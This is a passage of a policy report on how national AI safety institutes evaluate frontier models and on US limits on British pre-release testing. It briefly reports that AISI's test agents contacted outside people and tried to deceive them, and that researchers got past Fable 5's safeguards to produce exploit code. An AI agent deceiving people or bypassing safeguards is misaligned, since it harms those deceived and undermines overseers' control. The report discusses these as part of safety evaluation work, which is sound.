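- the number of attempts at each question, and how they add up to a score;
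- how well an AI judge agreed with people on a sample of answers;
- the uncertainty of the result, and any remark by the model that it might be in a test.

Vij and colleagues' report would not have met the second point. A buyer or regulator could give the list more force by rejecting reports that lack these details. The European Union's Code of Practice already requires its signatories to show that their evaluations are reproducible.

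The members also warn against tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, which they call one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, they suggest using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final test. Separating the questions prevents inflated scores but makes the final score less precise. An institute with 200 questions would have about 50 left for the final test. If the two institutes in the example had 50 independent questions each, their eight-point gap would be less than one standard error, down from 1.7. The members say the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that an evaluator with many questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

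Their advice on comparing results is that evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but may use different prompts for different models if the aim is to find out the most each can do. Two institutes could therefore both follow the advice and still report 70% and 62% for the same model, because one of them found a better prompt. If neither tuned its prompt on the final questions, the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do, and averaging the two would be a mistake.

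Individual members have since tried to answer three of the open questions, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute recommends starting with a test that takes few resources and testing further only if the result could change someone's decision. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. Singapore's institute describes how to test a whole system in a realistic setting. Each answer is the view of one institute, not of the Network. The members next plan to work on guidance for testing agents, where they have found their own results hardest to interpret.

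### Mutual recognition in ordinary measurement

In 1999, national measurement institutes signed an arrangement to recognise one another's calibrations. Because of it, a factory that exports scales can have its reference weights calibrated at home, and customers abroad will usually accept the certificate. AI institutes would gain a lot from a similar arrangement. An institute that could not get access to a model, a problem AISI feared in September 2026, could rely on a foreign institute's result instead.

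National institutes earn this recognition through key comparisons. They send an object such as a one-kilogram weight from one laboratory to the next. Each laboratory measures it and submits a value and an uncertainty, without knowing what the others found. The organisers combine the results into a reference value and publish how far each laboratory's value was from it.

Suppose one laboratory's result is 20 micrograms above the reference value, and the uncertainty of that difference is 30 micrograms. The result is consistent with the reference. A second laboratory's result is also 20 micrograms too high, but it claimed an uncertainty of 8, so it must find its error or admit to a larger uncertainty. Other countries can rely on the first laboratory's certificates, even if its equipment is worse, because it knows how wrong its results might be. Experts from other institutes also review each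 laboratory's procedures, and the institutes publish a list of the measurements each can make and how accurately.

AI testing partly meets the first condition, a stable object to measure. An open-weight model is a file, so every institute can have an identical copy, which is not possible with a metal weight. But the members warn in their July document that the same model may perform differently depending on who hosts it and how. A closed model is even less stable, because its developer can change it between one institute's test and the next.

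The institutes must also measure the same thing. An "acceptable" answer about copyright, for example, may differ between Kenya and Canada. Tests with a single right answer, such as finding a hidden password, avoid this problem. Tests of harmful advice will need a much more detailed definition of an acceptable answer, perhaps with separate versions for different legal systems.

The greatest obstacle is working out the total uncertainty in a result. For a score of 70% on 200 questions, the usual margin of error is about six percentage points either way, but that covers only the variation due to which questions were chosen. In the Japanese test, the judge's mistakes alone moved the failure rate by ten points. Poor elicitation could add a larger error, and nobody yet knows how to quantify it. An institute that can't state its total uncertainty is in the same position as the second laboratory,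 except that it doesn't know how much uncertainty to add.

Finally, each institute has to make its own measurement without seeing the others' results, but in the Network's exercises some members never ran a model, and in the second exercise the markers could see the judge's verdicts. Results also go out of date faster than in ordinary metrology, because AI models change within months, while a good comparison of physical weights stays useful for years. The institutes would therefore have to show that their methods agree on new models as well as the ones they compared.

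The ten members could still start with a small test. Each could download the same open-weight model, run it five times on each of the same 500 questions with known answers, and submit its scores and uncertainties before seeing anyone else's. They would not need a developer's permission, a secret dataset or an AI judge. If the scores differed by more than the stated uncertainties, the members would learn that they cannot yet rely on one another's results even for the easiest kind of test, and they could use the transcripts to find out why.

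## Governments that restrict foreign testing

Any institute can download an open-weight model, but a foreign institute can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees to share it and the US government allows it. AISI tested American models for more than two years before getting the US government's permission became a problem, in the summer of 2026.

### The export controls of June

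Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of organisations for defence against cyberattacks. A week later, a British minister confirmed in a House of Lords debate that AISI had tested both before their release.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order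 affected American organisations as well as foreign institutes. An American non-profit with a Canadian tester would have had to keep her off the models even if Anthropic had left them available to Americans.

The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company published after the controls ended, gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, most of them older or weaker, and all eight could do it. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could check it.

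The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers and a large amount of computing power. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reported that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back.

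In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore both dealt with government limits on who could use their models before the question of British testing came up in September.

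### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee that the institute lacked access. Kelly quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

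Anthropic has not publicly explained why AISI was excluded. Its launch announcement said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of US organisations, and that the company was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners. This suggests that the government had some say in who received the model, but not that it told Anthropic to exclude AISI. British officials who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

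On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report. An unnamed senior administration official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

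A British official, also speaking anonymously, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's version of the Bloomberg story. Neither company would comment, and the White House did not respond to either news organisation. Confirmation from both governments makes the request more credible than a single leak. But the news reports do not reproduce the text of the request, so outsiders cannot tell how long the American review was supposed to take or whether the request was also meant for other developers.

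It is also unclear whether the request was new. Bloomberg described it as a change of policy, but the American official had presented it as existing practice. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the beginning of the month. That fits the official's account only if the US government had tested Astra first.

British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. The government said on 25 September that AISI continued to work closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic. This could be true even if AISI was waiting for both companies' new models.

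### The October announcement

On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list the others, according to The Indian Express. The testing of Argon is weak evidence that the September request had ended, because Politico had reported that the request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google.

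Press reports are the stronger evidence that Washington reversed its position. The Telegraph reported that it did so after Narayan lobbied it, and Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, also called the announcement a reversal. Narayan spoke of working with the US government to "retain" access, which avoids conceding that Britain had lost any. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives to talk. Neither government has explained what persuaded the White House or whether Britain offered anything in return. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome was.

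AISI published no report on Argon on its blog in the two weeks after Narayan's announcement. It may still have tested the model, since it doesn't publish everything and its post on Astra came weeks after that model's release. The Next Web suggested in September that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which vetted organisations can apply to use. The product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, no longer limits access to American organisations but gives no indication of whether AISI tested the model before release.

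### The American case and the British case

The American security argument is that if a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, whoever has it first can either repair those flaws or exploit them. Each additional organisation with access is another place where a thief could steal a login. A government can therefore reasonably repair its own systems before it lets even friendly foreigners use the model.

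This justifies making AISI wait, but not excluding it, and even a wait can do harm. Suppose a developer has a model ready 45 days before a fixed release date and the US government tests it for 30 days, the maximum under the June executive order. AISI then has 15 days to test it. If the model is ready 30 days before release, AISI gets no time. American and British organisations also use much of the same software, so British testers might find flaws that American agencies need to repair.

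One argument for restricting foreign testing is that the companies are American, which is a concern about who controls their technology. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Next Web pointed out that a government with this view could see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. But AISI has no power to govern that technology. In June, a member of the House of Lords complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 even though AISI had found ways around its safeguards. The companies also sell their models abroad, so foreign users bear some of the risk.

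The British government argues that AI risks do not stop at national borders, and its experience in April supports this. AISI tested Anthropic's earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). On 15 April, ministers cited the tests in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). Without AISI's access to the model, ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's own description of the danger.

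A second tester may also find faults that the first one missed. For example, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a technique that Anthropic then had to block. If one institute has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, two such institutes working independently have an 84% chance between them (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). The gain is smaller if they use similar methods, because they will tend to miss the same flaws.

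Each additional tester adds to the risk of an accident, which is a difficulty for Britain. In July, AISI's own test agents contacted people outside the institute and tried to deceive them. Nothing in the reports indicates that this prompted the American request, but a cautious official could reasonably have raised it. On 1 October, AISI described how it had tightened security for its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained. Better security at AISI would answer this objection more convincingly than repeating that risks cross borders.

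### What other countries can do

Critics of the voluntary system want governments to make independent testing compulsory. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued for this after the Mythos 5.1 episode, saying that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". A British law could require Anthropic to consent to testing, but it could not require the US government to consent.

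An institute that waits until a model is on sale loses its early warning and has to test through the safeguards, which can distort its results. For example, when Fable 5 blocks a request, it passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells the user, but a careless tester could still record Opus's answer as Fable's. Waiting also helps little with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic never offered to the general public. And a government can cut off access to a released model, as the June controls did for almost three weeks.

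Open-weight models are more dependable, because nobody can withdraw a file that an institute has already downloaded. However, they lag behind closed models. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the lag holds, open models will take until between January and April 2027 to match the cyber ability of a closed model released on 1 September 2026.

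The institute also needs computers that a foreign company cannot switch off. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). AISI is better placed than most evaluators because it has dedicated access to publicly funded supercomputers.

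Countries with smaller institutes, or none, can rely on another country's results. Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, said in April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In May, AISI agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute. A country that relies on AISI can't choose what to test and has to trust the results without checking them. It also depends indirectly on American consent, because AISI has no findings to share on a model that the US government keeps from it. The US centre's results would be an alternative, but officials reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments. AISI's blog still carried a joint assessment by the two institutes, of the open-weight model Kimi K3, in July.

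A fallback that takes fewer resources is to examine what the developer publishes. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compares that card with earlier Anthropic cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not how dangerous the models are. Such a review can show that a developer has stopped reporting a test, but it cannot find a danger that the developer missed.

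Governments that control a large market might instead make access a condition of doing business there. The European Union is the obvious candidate because it already has the legal power to demand models. Yet after months of talks, its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got only Mythos 5 in September, when American organisations already had Mythos 5.1. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Closing a market would also deprive local hospitals and companies of the product. And the threat has little force against a government willing to cut off foreign customers itself, as the US government was in June.

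The most ambitious response is to build a model at home. Lord Tarassenko, who declared his interest as an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the House of Lords that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for millions of pounds instead of billions. Such a model would probably be far from the frontier. The government prefers to invest 1.6 billion pounds in British AI companies and hardware, hoping to control parts of the supply chain that other countries need. The Oxford researchers propose sharing the cost of frontier models with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium like the one that created Airbus.

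A home-built model would give the country's testers complete access, including to the parameters. It would also give the country's hospitals and companies an alternative if Washington cut them off again. But building it would take years and use money and specialists that could have gone into testing. Testers would also learn very little from it about the American models that people in the country would go on using in the meantime. The institute would still need both consents to test those models before release.
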